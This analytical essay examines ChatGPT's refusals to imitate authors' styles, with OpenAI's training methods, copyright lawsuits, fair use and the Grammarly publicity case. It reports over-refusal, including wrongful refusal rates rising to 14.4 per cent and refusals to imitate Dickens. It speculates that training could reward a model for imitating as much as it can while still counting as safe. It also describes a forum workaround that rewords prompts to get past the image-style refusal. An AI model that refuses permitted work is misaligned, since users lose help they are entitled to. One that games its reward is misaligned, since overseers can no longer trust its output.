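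OpenAI cited artists' concerns as the reason for its image rule. It did not mention copyright, the reason ChatGPT gave Engadget for declining to imitate Agatha Christie. OpenAI also presented the rule as provisional, applying it to "this version" of the generator while the company learned how artists used it.

The rule was tested immediately, when users began turning their photographs into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that made *Spirited Away* and *My Neighbor Totoro*. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model gets image generation update* compared the results to tracing the studio's homework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, adopted a Ghibli-style profile picture, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*.

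eWeek's headline treats the living-artist refusal as the end of the trend, but the refusal applies to artists and a studio isn't one. The Decoder reports OpenAI's explanation that it still blocked artists' names in prompts but allowed the styles of studios, so that fans could make creative work. Even so, ChatGPT sometimes blocked requests for Ghibli pictures.

Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded the studio and directed both of those films, was alive in March 2025, so under the rule ChatGPT should have refused a portrait in his style but drawn one in Ghibli's. The two portraits could look almost the same, so the distinction is hard to justify from the pictures themselves. The rule limits the use of an artist's name more than it protects the look of the artist's work.

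The nearest counterpart in prose would be a house style, such as that of *The Economist* or Mills & Boon romances. If ChatGPT treats text as OpenAI treated images, it should write a Mills & Boon chapter but decline to imitate one of the publisher's living novelists. None of the reports on the July tests mentions such a request.

The system card describes several points at which OpenAI can block an image. The chat model can decline to call the image generator, classifiers can block the prompt, and a monitoring model can block the finished image. OpenAI does not say which of these enforces the rule on artists.

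Its measurements show that, on difficult prompts from outside testers, adding refusals by the chat model to the other safeguards reduced unsafe results from 4.5 to 2.9 per cent. Adding them also raised wrongful refusals, in which the system declines something that policy allows, from 5.9 to 14.4 per cent. On prompts meant to resemble everyday use, wrongful refusals rose only from 0.4 to 0.7 per cent.

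These figures cover OpenAI's safety policies in general, not artists' styles in particular. Still, they make it more plausible that ChatGPT's refusal to imitate Charles Dickens was a mistake.

It is uncertain whether the rule still applies. The March 2025 wording refers to an image generator that OpenAI has since replaced, and OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, dated 21 April, does not mention artists' styles. But the card describes the new safeguards as resting on the same foundations as those of the previous image model, so the refusal may well have carried over.

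### Replacing a name with a description

A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions on literally EVERYTHING*, shows how a user could get around the image rule by rewording a request. The request was for an image in the style of the American photographer Alex Webb. One poster explains that ChatGPT will refuse because Webb is a living artist, and recommends describing the look with "adjectives and photography terms" instead. The poster's sample prompt describes a street where golden-orange sunlight filters through a dusty haze.

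The user rewrites the request by working out what makes Webb's photographs recognisable and describing those features instead of naming him.

ChatGPT's substitute for King also starts from qualities associated with his work, but they are of a different kind. Golden light through haze is part of how a Webb photograph looks, so the rewritten prompt keeps some of his style and drops only his name. But "small-town dread" is a mood that King shares with many horror writers, so a story based on it may contain none of the habits found in his sentences.

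ChatGPT's usual substitute for the style of Joan Pettifer, an invented novelist, would keep only the small-town comedy. A prompt modeled on the Webb example would instead list her prose habits, and should produce something very like the passage about the cold soup.

Users also see less of the process with text than with images. The person who asked for a Webb photograph can read the new prompt, remove the haze and add a shadow. When ChatGPT writes a substitute for King, the same model chooses the qualities and writes the story, and the user sees at most a short list of "hallmarks". The list may leave out features that ChatGPT used, so users can't rely on it to judge how much of King's style the story contains.

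### Training a model to give partial answers

OpenAI has published a training method that could produce this kind of substitute. Earlier safety training mostly taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on whether the request was acceptable. In August 2025, with the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI described safe completion, which evaluates the model's answer instead of the user's request. The model can give whatever help the rules allow, even if that is less than the user wanted.

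During training, the model writes answers to sample requests and receives a score for each. An answer that breaks a safety policy loses some or all of its reward, however useful it is. Among safe answers, the more helpful ones score higher, and declining part of a request while offering a good alternative counts as helpful. In simplified form:

reward = safety × helpfulness

Suppose OpenAI counted close imitation of a living author as a breach and trained ChatGPT on a request for Pettifer's style. A perfect imitation might score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 1 and 0.1, giving 0.1. An original small-town comedy might score 1 and 0.6, giving 0.6. ChatGPT would learn to decline the imitation and write the comedy.

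The model might also learn to go a little further. To use invented numbers, a comedy that kept one or two of Pettifer's habits might score 0.9 for safety and 0.8 for helpfulness, giving it a reward of 0.72, higher than the more cautious version's. Training would then push the model to imitate as much as it could without lowering its reward. The result would look like the *Odyssey* opening that ChatGPT wrote for Keverenge after declining to clone King.

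OpenAI does use safe completion for images. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a thinking mode, in which the system reasons about a request before drawing, and OpenAI trained it to turn prohibited requests into permissible ones. The company tested the thinking and standard modes with prompts designed to produce prohibited images. In thinking mode, 464 of 6,944 images (6.7 per cent) broke the rules, compared with 685 of 3,112 (22.0 per cent) in standard mode, not counting what the filters would have blocked. OpenAI attributes the difference to the training. The test covered categories such as violence and sexual content, so it doesn't show that OpenAI trained the system to rewrite requests for artists' styles.

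The Model Spec gives examples of partial answers in text. When a user asks for a sexually explicit story set on a train, the recommended reply is to decline the explicit part and tell a "non-graphic but still steamy" story. ChatGPT similarly offers atmospheric horror when it declines to imitate King.

But the Spec also limits how much a partial answer may give away. In another example, a user wants to build a bomb and asks the model to calculate its volume. OpenAI marks a reply that refuses but still gives the formula as a violation, with the comment "Denies the intent but helps anyway". A bomb is far more serious than a pastiche, but if OpenAI forbids close imitation of King, the same logic would count against a reply that declines to imitate him and then does it well. OpenAI has not published a definition of close imitation, so it is unclear whether Keverenge's *Odyssey* broke the rule.

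OpenAI has also not documented using safe completion for authors' styles. It may have trained ChatGPT this way on requests that name an author, but an instruction in the system prompt could have led to the same kind of answer.

### Stated intentions and unstated motives

These documents show what OpenAI says it wants from its models. In the October 2025 Spec, the company warned that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and KIberblick quotes the same warning from the October 2026 version. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Spec a "north star" and present tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow it. Even a clear written rule on imitating authors would therefore not show how often ChatGPT followed it.

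The documents are even less helpful on motive, because OpenAI's stated goals can conflict. One goal of the Spec is to protect the company "from legal and reputational harm", so OpenAI openly allows legal risk to influence how its models behave. It also has a financial reason to prevent infringing text, because its *Service terms* (2026) require it to cover API customers against claims that the models' output infringes someone's intellectual property, with exceptions that depend partly on what the customer knew or should have known. But the Spec also aims to maximise users' freedom, and in February 2025 OpenAI wrote that people should be able to create "without arbitrary restrictions". Either goal could have prevailed when a user asked for writing in King's style.

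In its October 2025 Spec, OpenAI also commits to being transparent with ChatGPT's users about "the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior", and to further transparency when it significantly changes that behaviour, for example through system messages. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI left the set of principles containing this commitment unchanged in October 2026. If the company deliberately instructed ChatGPT in July to stop imitating authors, its silence is hard to reconcile with the commitment, unless it considered the change insignificant. If the refusals were an unintended result of training for something else, OpenAI may have had no decision to announce.

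## Copyright law and the authors' lawsuits

Most press accounts explain ChatGPT's refusals as a legal precaution. Keverenge wrote that OpenAI "hopes to protect itself from more legal trouble", and The Next Web thought the change looked "less like a craft decision than a legal one". Neither quotes anyone at OpenAI about the reason. US copyright law does not protect an author's style, so OpenAI has stopped doing something it was probably free to do. The legal explanation can still be right, but only because style may matter in a copyright case even though it is not protected.

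### Why copyright leaves style free

*17 U.S.C. §102. Subject matter of copyright* protects original works of authorship once the author has fixed them in a lasting form, such as a manuscript or a computer file. Subsection (b) excludes "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". Judges in California and other western states can read juries a shorter version from the Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*: "Only the expression of an idea or fact can be copyrighted."

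Copyright belongs to a particular work, while a style runs through many works. To claim a style, an author would have to extract a general way of writing from several books, and the result would be close to a method, which is on the list of exclusions. Style itself is not on that list, and it can look more like expression than like an idea because it consists of how an author puts things. But protecting it would also restrict later writers. If Hemingway had owned short declarative sentences, he could have sued many of the next generation of American novelists.

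A similar style can still count against someone who has also copied other parts of a work. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that a film poster infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover showing the view west from Ninth Avenue. The judge called style one ingredient of expression and gave weight to the resemblance. But the poster also reproduced details of Steinberg's buildings and the layout of his streets, so the case doesn't show that style alone would have been enough. The same court is now hearing the authors' case against OpenAI.

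### Two scenes after Stephen King

An author who sues over a new text must prove that the defendant copied the author's work and that the new text is substantially similar to what copyright protects in that work. Copying is usually the easier of the two to prove when a chatbot's maker trained it on the book. Substantial similarity depends on which elements of the book appear in the new text.

A chatbot might imitate Stephen King by writing, "Dale Pruitt had sold paint in Pell Falls, Maine, for thirty-one years, and in all that time (he would tell the sheriff this later, twice) the mixing machine had never once called him by name." The sentence has much of King's manner: the ordinary job, the small town, the aside in brackets and the early hint that something will go wrong. But Dale, his shop and his machine are new. To claim infringement, King would have to name a particular book that the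 scene resembles, because a general resemblance to forty of them would not be enough.

A chatbot can infringe Stephen King's copyright without imitating his style. Suppose it writes a scene set at the boiler of the Overlook Hotel, where Jack Torrance, a writer who has given up drinking, is the winter caretaker. Snow has closed the road. His wife, Wendy, and his son, Danny, who can see the hotel's past, are asleep upstairs, and a voice urges Jack to kill them. The characters, setting and plot come from *The Shining* (1977), so a jury could find the scene substantially similar to the novel even if every sentence were new and written in the style of a technical manual.

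A scene with a nameless caretaker, his wife and a clairvoyant boy in a snowbound hotel falls between the two. Courts in New York apply the "more discerning observer" test to such cases, setting aside the unprotected elements and comparing the rest. Copyright doesn't protect haunted hotels, drinkers or snowstorms in general, but it may protect the particular family and the order of events. Even a substantially similar scene may be lawful if it qualifies as fair use, as some parodies do.

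ChatGPT's refusals apply to requests for an author's style, which copyright does not protect. A user who asks for a new chapter of *The Shining* names no author but asks for something much more likely to infringe, and none of the July tests tried a request of that kind. Keverenge's request for the opening of the *Odyssey* in Stephen King's style carried very little copyright risk, because the plot is in the public domain and nobody can own a style, but ChatGPT declined it.

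### What the authors complained of in 2023

The novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad brought the first of the authors' suits in San Francisco on 28 June 2023. The comedian Sarah Silverman and two novelists followed on 7 July with the same lawyers. The novelist Michael Chabon and four other writers sued on 8 September. Later that month the Authors Guild, the main American writers' organisation, sued in New York, and *The New York Times* sued there in December.

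The California plaintiffs complained mainly that OpenAI had copied their books to train its models. OpenAI had not disclosed which books it used, so the lawyers in the *Tremblay v. OpenAI complaint* (2023) used published sizes to estimate that a dataset OpenAI called Books2 was 42 times the size of an earlier collection of about 7,000 books, or roughly 294,000 titles. They argued that only "shadow libraries", websites that distribute pirated books, had ever offered that many.

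These complaints use style as evidence. Tremblay's lawyers pleaded that a model asked for an author's style draws on patterns it learned from that author's work, and the *Silverman v. OpenAI complaint* (2023) repeats the paragraph. The *Chabon v. OpenAI class action complaint* (2023) gives examples. Asked for a paragraph in the style of Chabon's *The Amazing Adventures of Kavalier & Clay*, ChatGPT wrote of "the weight of the world at war". For Matthew Klam's *Who is Rich?*, it produced passages "authentically written" in Klam's style, including one about the "treacherous waters of midlife". The plaintiffs inferred that OpenAI must have copied the books.

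These examples are weak evidence of imitation. War and midlife are the novels' subjects, which ChatGPT could have learned from reviews, and chatbots use phrases like "treacherous waters" whichever author they are imitating. But the argument did not depend on good imitations, because Chabon was suing over the copying of his books and did not claim to own his style.

Silverman's lawyers argued much more broadly that every output is an infringing derivative work because the models depend on information extracted from the books. On that view, a ChatGPT recipe would infringe Silverman's memoir just as much as an imitation of her style would. In February 2024, a California judge dismissed the claim based on this argument.

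The Authors Guild came closest to treating imitation as an injury. In its complaint, quoted in *Class Action Says Makers of ChatGPT Engaged in 'Systematic Theft'*, the Guild objects to material that "is based on, mimics, summarizes, or paraphrases" the authors' books and harms the market for them. According to Mind Matters' *Lawsuit Champions Human Creativity Over AI Mimicry* (2023), the Guild also alleged that ChatGPT had until recently provided verbatim quotes from copyrighted books but no longer did. If so, OpenAI had already restricted how ChatGPT quoted books while authors were complaining, which is a precedent for the 2026 change. The earlier restriction, however, concerned authors' sentences, which copyright does protect.

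Some reports on the refusals mention a complaint about ChatGPT's "uncanny ability" to generate text like that in copyrighted works. Ars Technica's report, excerpted at length in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Starts Blocking Direct Requests To Copy an Author's Style*, attributed the phrase to one of the lawsuits, and The Next Web attributed it to a complaint. It seems to come instead from a website where Joseph Saveri and Matthew Butterick, the lawyers for Tremblay and Silverman, wrote that authors and publishers had contacted them with this concern. Garfinkle, in *Sarah Silverman Is Suing OpenAI and Meta For 'Copyright Infringement'*, and Davis, in *Sarah Silverman is suing OpenAI and Meta for copyright infringement*, both quote the passage from the site. The phrase does not occur in the factual allegations of the Tremblay, Silverman or Chabon complaints. It describes text similar to that found in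 books, which is closer to copying than to style.

### The October 2025 ruling on ChatGPT's outputs

In April 2025 a dozen such cases were combined before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). On 27 October 2025 Stein denied OpenAI's request to dismiss the authors' claim that ChatGPT's answers infringed their books.

The authors had not attached any ChatGPT answers to their complaint, but Stein considered those they submitted later. He relied on two about George R.R. Martin's work. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) describes them as a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel. Stein wrote that a reasonable jury could find the summary substantially similar to the novel because it incorporated "such copyrightable elements of Martin's original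 work as setting, plot, and characters" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim*, 2025).

In the ruling, Stein also said that the summary conveys the "overall tone and feel" of the novel and does so "by parroting the plot, characters, and themes", according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors' class action lawsuit against OpenAI moves forward*. Because he was describing the story's content, the remark does not mean that the ruling protects style. A summary by ChatGPT has none of Martin's sentences and little of his manner. The answers that allowed the authors' claim to proceed thus took Martin's story but not his style, which ChatGPT now refuses to imitate for any living author, even when the request doesn't involve the author's story.

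Stein decided only that the allegations could support a verdict, which allowed the claim to go forward, and he left fair use for later. He said most of the other outputs were much less detailed than his two examples. According to Particle.news' *Judge Lets Authors' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI Advance*, he struck out allegations about newer models, including GPT-5, and limited the case to models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o Mini. The case does not cover the models that began refusing in July 2026.

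### The New York case in late 2026

On 4 September 2026 both sides in the authors' case asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. The Authors Guild (2026) and its fellow plaintiffs want him to rule that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft infringed copyright by pirating books, copying them to train AI and trading them with each other "as currency". All three acts took place before ChatGPT answered any prompts. OpenAI (2026) also asked for a hearing on its motion.

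The US Department of Justice also intervened on 4 September, urging Stein to treat training on copyrighted works as fair use. By the end of October, 52 outside parties had offered briefs, 26 for the plaintiffs, 18 for the defendants and eight for neither (Albanese, 2026, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*). Writers' groups were divided, with PEN America backing the plaintiffs and the Authors Alliance backing OpenAI and Microsoft.

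The parties finished their written arguments in November. In *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), updated on 24 November, the Authors Guild said it expected the court to schedule a hearing and then rule based on an agreed record of facts. At the start of December, the authors' case was still waiting for a hearing date, and Stein had not ruled on fair use.

### Fair use and market dilution

Fair use is a defence for someone who has copied without permission. A court weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. A use is "transformative" under the first factor if it gives the copied material a new purpose. An imitation of style could matter under the fourth factor, because a book can lose sales to a competitor that copies none of its sentences.

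Two federal judges in California applied these factors to language models in June 2025. *Fair Use and AI Training* (Levi, Chiruvolu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rulings came two days apart and both treated training as highly transformative. The judges disagreed about training's effect on the market.

In the case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* describes how the company set out to build a permanent library of "all the books in the world". Anthropic downloaded some books from pirate sites and bought others, tore off their bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup held that training on the books was fair use but sent the claim over the pirated library copies to trial.

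Alsup had little sympathy for authors who feared competition, and compared their complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce a flood of rival books. He thought it plainly lawful for a person to read the modern classics and then emulate a blend of their best writing. He also observed that Claude had not given the public any single author's identifiable style, and he left open whether such a style could be protected. A user who requests a pastiche of Stephen King wants a single author's identifiable style. A cautious lawyer at OpenAI could therefore read the order as support for training and still find in it a reason to stop writing like King on request.

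Judge Vince Chhabria, who decided the case against Meta, took the danger to authors' sales far more seriously. In a passage quoted by Mass Law Blog, he reasoned that a language model can "generate literally millions of secondary works" with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity that went into the originals. The resulting loss of sales is called market dilution. For example, if 1,000 horror novels share 100,000 sales equally, each sells 100 copies. If 4,000 machine-written novels then take an equal share of the same 100,000 sales, each novel sells 20 copies, even though no book has copied another.

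Judge Chhabria doubted that AI-generated books would take many sales from well-known authors, whose readers want a book by that author. He was more worried about newcomers. By his reasoning, a ChatGPT story with "small-town dread" would hurt a new horror writer about as much as an imitation of Stephen King would, so refusing to imitate King while still writing such stories would do little to reduce market dilution.

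Meta still won. The authors had shown only speculative harm, and Chhabria wrote that they left him "no choice", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Fair Use Loss to Meta Shows Copyright Plaintiffs How to Win* (2025). His remarks on dilution therefore did not decide the case and do not bind Stein.

The US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, had adopted the same theory a month earlier, in a pre-publication report on AI training. It went further than either judge on style, arguing that output imitating an author's style can harm the author's market even if it is not substantially similar to any particular work. But in a 2024 report on digital replicas, it had declined to recommend a new protection for style. In the Office's view, an author cannot sue someone merely for imitating her style, but a court may count a large number of imitations against a company that copied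 her books to train its AI.

Copyright does not protect an author's style, but OpenAI still had reason to worry about pastiche, mainly because its defence of its training depends partly on how the trained models affect authors' markets. A chatbot that imitates Stephen King on demand would make that defence harder before a judge who accepts the US Copyright Office's view of market harm.

Stein may not accept market dilution. The Justice Department rejects it, and the law professor Matthew Sag supports the department's position. In his *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he argues that individual rights are a poor fit for such speculative, collective harms. Yet he allows that "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances, which leaves some room to consider harm from a text that competes with a book without infringing it. The Copyright Alliance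 (2026), which represents copyright owners, disputes that training is transformative at all and argues that OpenAI is wrong to rely on the Anthropic and Meta rulings.

The evidence of lost sales before Judge Stein is contested. In October he struck a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human-written ones, after OpenAI's lawyers accused its author of failing to disclose a funding conflict. The author denies the conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the motion. Supporters of the theory can also cite an experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), which compared AI imitations of 50 award-winning authors with imitations by trained writers.

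Microsoft has replied with sales figures. Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026), a briefing from a company that sells writing software, reports that print sales of 125 of the plaintiffs' books, all from before 2017, declined more slowly after ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot appeared than before. This is weak evidence that the chatbots did no harm, because sales of an ageing book often level off anyway. A novel might sell 10,000 copies one year, 6,000 the next and 5,000 the year after. Dilution should also hurt new writers most, and the sample leaves out every writer who has started since 2017.

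### Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup's order left Anthropic facing a trial over its pirated books, but the company settled. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the owners of copyrights in works it had downloaded from certain pirate datasets. That is an estimated $3,000 per book, which implies about 500,000 books. The court gave the settlement preliminary approval in the autumn of 2025.

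Under the agreement, a novelist's eligibility for payment depended on whether her book was in the pirate datasets, not on whether Claude had imitated her style. The agreement did not settle claims over Claude's outputs.

Spider's Web opened its 29 July 2026 article on ChatGPT's refusals by reporting that an American court had resolved the case against Anthropic the week before and ordered the company to pay. It suggested that OpenAI was tightening ChatGPT to avoid repeating its competitor's mistakes. The report probably refers to the court's final approval of the settlement. Approval makes a settlement binding, but the judge finds only that the terms are fair to the class, not that the defendant broke the law. Anthropic's costly mistake was to download pirated books, and OpenAI cannot correct a mistake of that kind by having ChatGPT refuse to imitate the style of authors such as Agatha Christie.

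Hajdari's headline, which calls the refusals a "copyright win", is similarly misleading. No court ordered the change, and authors gained no right they could enforce if OpenAI reversed it.

### Did OpenAI act to lower its legal risk?

The timing is consistent with a link to the lawsuits. Testers first reported the refusals in July 2026, less than two months before both sides asked Stein to rule. If Spider's Web's report is right, ChatGPT also began refusing to imitate dead authors within days of the final decision on the largest copyright settlement in US history.

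The timing is some evidence of a legal reason for the refusals, but weaker evidence than The Next Web suggests, because developments in these cases were so frequent. More than half of the 37 months between Tremblay's complaint and Ars Technica's report fall within two months of a complaint, ruling, report or filing mentioned above. If ChatGPT had begun refusing in November 2023 or May 2025, the press could have found an equally good legal reason.

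ChatGPT gave Engadget a more specific reason for refusing to imitate Christie, copyright, which The Next Web calls "the tell". But that explanation may come from ChatGPT's refusals to recite copyrighted books. If it has been refusing those requests since 2023, it could easily repeat the explanation in its new refusals to imitate authors.

The spread of refusals from living to dead authors is better evidence of legal caution than ChatGPT's account of itself. A company that wanted only to spare working writers' feelings could limit refusals to living authors, as OpenAI did with artists. Legal caution would explain extending them to recently dead authors such as Christie and Hemingway, whose estates can still sue for infringement.

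Neither motive explains refusing to imitate Dickens, who is dead and whose books are out of copyright, but this barely weakens the idea that OpenAI was being careful. Wrongly refusing to imitate Dickens annoys a user, while wrongly imitating King may produce text that is used as evidence in court. A hastily written rule will cause needless refusals, and a company weighing those risks will accept many of them to avoid one bad answer.

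It is harder to explain why OpenAI would start with style. A company worried mainly about infringement should first stop the detailed summaries and sequel outlines that Stein described. OpenAI may have restricted those too, since nobody seems to have tested them in July. But if ChatGPT will outline a new Martin novel and won't write one paragraph in his style, the restriction is a poor way to avoid infringement.

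OpenAI may instead have been thinking about future changes to the law. Robert Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Law that no earlier technology had imitated the styles of individual creators so well and so cheaply, and Keverenge notes that the litigation is adding to pressure on lawmakers to revise the rules. A company could reasonably give up a minor feature now to weaken the case for a new law. It might also worry about other claims, such as the right of publicity, or want better relations with publishers whose books it hopes to license, and any of these motives would lead to much the same refusals.

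Legal caution is still the most likely single motive, mainly because the refusal extends to dead authors whose books remain in copyright. The evidence is circumstantial, and OpenAI has given no reason. Keverenge's confident statement of what the company "hopes" is a sensible guess.

### What refusing now could do about past training

If OpenAI infringed copyright by downloading and copying books, it did so when it made the copies. ChatGPT's later refusal to imitate living authors' styles would not undo that infringement. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful.

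The refusals could help OpenAI more with fair use, because judges look at the output that reaches the public. Alsup noted that Anthropic had placed filters between Claude and its users and that the authors had not alleged that any infringing text reached users. He wrote that their case would have been different if it had. The Copyright Office also thought that effective limits on output could weigh in a developer's favour. Sag argues in his brief that courts should judge whether training is transformative by the outputs "under realistic conditions", which would include the safeguards users normally encounter.

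The parties in New York are already fighting over what counts as realistic. Entangled Text reports that the authors' expert obtained 437 verbatim reproductions from 43 of 212 books, while Microsoft found none in Copilot's logs for 202 titles. The expert's result shows what someone could extract by trying, but the logs are a better guide to what ordinary users received, at least from Copilot. A refusal to imitate King would not change either figure, because a pastiche contains no verbatim passages. The refusal would matter only if Stein counted stylistic imitation as market harm.

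Stein has limited the case to older models, so the question of their effect on the market concerns what they wrote for users before the refusals began in July 2026. The refusals could matter more to a remedy. The authors have asked for an injunction as well as money, and OpenAI could argue that it has already stopped one of the practices they object to. The authors would reply that OpenAI changed ChatGPT without notice and could change it back the same way.

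The authors would have trouble using the refusals as an admission of wrongdoing. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars plaintiffs from citing a later precaution as proof that earlier conduct was wrongful, so that defendants aren't discouraged from making improvements. But courts can admit such evidence for other purposes, including to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. Silverman's lawyers alleged in 2023 that OpenAI had "the right and ability to control the output" of its models. If OpenAI ever denied that it could control how its models respond to an author's name, the authors could use ChatGPT's answers about King to challenge that denial.

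The refusals offer the most protection against future lawsuits. An author who sues over GPT-5.6 or a later model will have to rely on that model's output, and if it consistently refused to imitate her, she will have fewer imitations to show the court.

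## Legal claims over an author's name: the Grammarly case

In March 2026, four months before testers reported ChatGPT's refusals, the journalist Julia Angwin sued the company behind Grammarly, a program that edits users' writing. She alleged that Grammarly had put her name on editing advice she never gave. Copyright law offers little protection in such a case. Angwin relied mainly on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name or identity.

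### How Expert Review worked

Grammarly launched its Expert Review tool in August 2025 for subscribers paying $12 a month. According to Angwin's complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), when a subscriber uploaded a text, the software displayed a message that it was "finding experts to review your piece". It then showed a message such as "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a line about her career. Short comments then appeared under her name beside particular passages, including "Lead with personal stake" and "Sharpen the opening". Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion "inspired" by Angwin, and a button let the user insert an example into the text.

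Grammarly's software chose the experts, so the subscriber did not have to ask for Angwin. The names came "right from the popular LLMs", meaning language models like those behind ChatGPT. Shishir Mehrotra, chief executive of Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, gave this account in an interview with The Verge's editor, Patel (2026), in *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me*. The experts included Stephen King and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Angwin's essay in *The New York Times*, excerpted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, also mentions the feminist author bell hooks, who died in 2021.

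The advice seems to have been generic. Patel found a suggestion under his name to add "emotional or stakes-based words" to a headline. He said he had never given such an edit in more than 15 years. Mehrotra agreed that the feature was bad and that it is very hard to tell from people's published work how they edit.

### The lawsuit and Superhuman's defence

Angwin learned about the tool from an article by another journalist, Casey Newton, and sued in federal court in Manhattan on 11 March. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review used without consent, a group she estimates at hundreds of people or more. Three of her four claims rest on the right of publicity, under California's common law, section 3344 of California's Civil Code, and sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law. In the fourth, for unjust enrichment, she seeks the money Superhuman earned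 from the names.

Superhuman first let experts opt out by email, then withdrew the tool. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026) confirms that the company announced the withdrawal earlier on the day Angwin sued. Mehrotra apologised for the feature but called the legal claims "without merit".

Mehrotra argues that Grammarly was attributing ideas to their sources, as any writer should. He says each suggestion identified and linked to the work that had inspired it, and notices stated that the experts had no relationship with the company. Patel replied that the lawsuit is about using names commercially, which a company can do without impersonating anyone. He also objected that nobody can attribute to him something he never said. Patel's argument is stronger, because a language model wrote "Sharpen the opening", whereas a footnote to Angwin's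 book credits her with something in the book.

The class action is weaker on which state's law applies. Angwin lives in New York but wants California law to cover the whole class, because Superhuman built the tool there. According to Schneider (2026), in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, most courts instead apply the law of the home state of each person whose name a company has used. If the judge does the same, Angwin may keep her New York claim but lose the California claims on which the national class depends.

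The names evidently had some market value. PC Gamer's *First Grammarly cloned me without permission* (2026) reports that another AI company later offered one of the writers on Grammarly's list $2,000 for permission to do much the same thing. At that price, 500 names would have cost Superhuman $1 million, while Grammarly says it earns $700 million a year.

The case is before Judge John G. Koeltl. In June 2026, Law360's case-tracking page, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), still listed only the filing, so the court had apparently not yet tested the claims.

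### Why the claims attach to a name

Abigail Roberson sued a flour company for putting her portrait on its advertising posters without asking her, and lost in New York's highest court in 1902. The state legislature responded with a statute. Section 50 now forbids using "the name, portrait, picture, likeness, or voice of any living person" for advertising or trade without written consent. California's section 3344 has a similar list that also includes signatures, but neither list includes writing style.

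California's common law protects "identity", a broader term. Authors Alliance's *Will the Grammarly Lawsuit Show Us Yet Another Area Where Existing Law* (2026) cites *White v. Samsung*, in which a robot dressed to look like the game-show host Vanna White was enough to evoke her identity. An author could argue that her famous style identifies her just as clearly. Schneider warns companies that replicating a recognisable person's writing style may be risky even without the name, but he cites no case in which an author won on that basis.

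Such an author would have to show that the public recognises her in the imitation. Samsung's robot wore a wig and a gown and stood beside the board from White's show, so viewers could hardly think of anyone else. The passage about the cold soup has all the habits of the invented novelist Joan Pettifer, but most readers would not think of her or any other particular writer.

Angwin says the advice given under her name was nothing like her own, which was part of the injury because readers might blame her for it. Her claim depends on the use of her name, however bad the imitation, so she probably would not have one over an excellent imitation that left her name out.

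False endorsement is a separate claim under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. It applies when a seller uses someone's identity in a way likely to make buyers think the person approved the product or took part in it. Rothman (2026) notes in *Grammarly Lawsuit Shows Existing Laws Can Combat Deepfakes* that Angwin did not include this claim, which Rothman considers especially promising.

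It would also give Superhuman's disclaimers more weight. A spokesperson quoted in Literary Hub's *Grammarly pulled its weird AI feature impersonating writers without permission* said the tool did not "claim endorsement or direct participation from those experts". A subscriber who noticed the disclaimers might not have been confused, in which case the false-endorsement claim would fail. New York's section 50 requires only commercial use without written consent, not confusion.

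Visual artists have come closer than authors to a claim over style. In 2023, several of them sued the makers of image generators, and their claims included violations of their right of publicity. In its defence brief, *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al* (2023), DeviantArt called the right-of-publicity claims an attempt to punish protected speech. The judge dismissed those claims. But in 2024 he let the artists pursue Midjourney for false endorsement, because the company had published a list of thousands of artists whose styles its software could imitate. He also allowed a related claim over the distinctive look of their work. The ruling, which relied heavily on the published list, decided only that the case could continue.

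### Bette Midler's voice and a writer's voice

The nearest precedent for an imitation that doesn't use the person's name is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler to perform "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. Her agent declined, so the agency hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. The agency had a licence for the song and did not use Midler's name or picture.

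The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Midler could still sue under California's common law, which bars companies from deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. She could not rely on Section 3344 because the voice in the commercial was the other singer's. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

Much of this applies to Stephen King. His prose is distinctive and widely known, and anyone who asks for it by name is imitating him deliberately. Suppose a paint company asked King for an advertisement, he refused, and the company ran the story of Dale Pruitt and his mixing machine instead, without mentioning King. He could argue that the company had done to him what Ford did to Midler.

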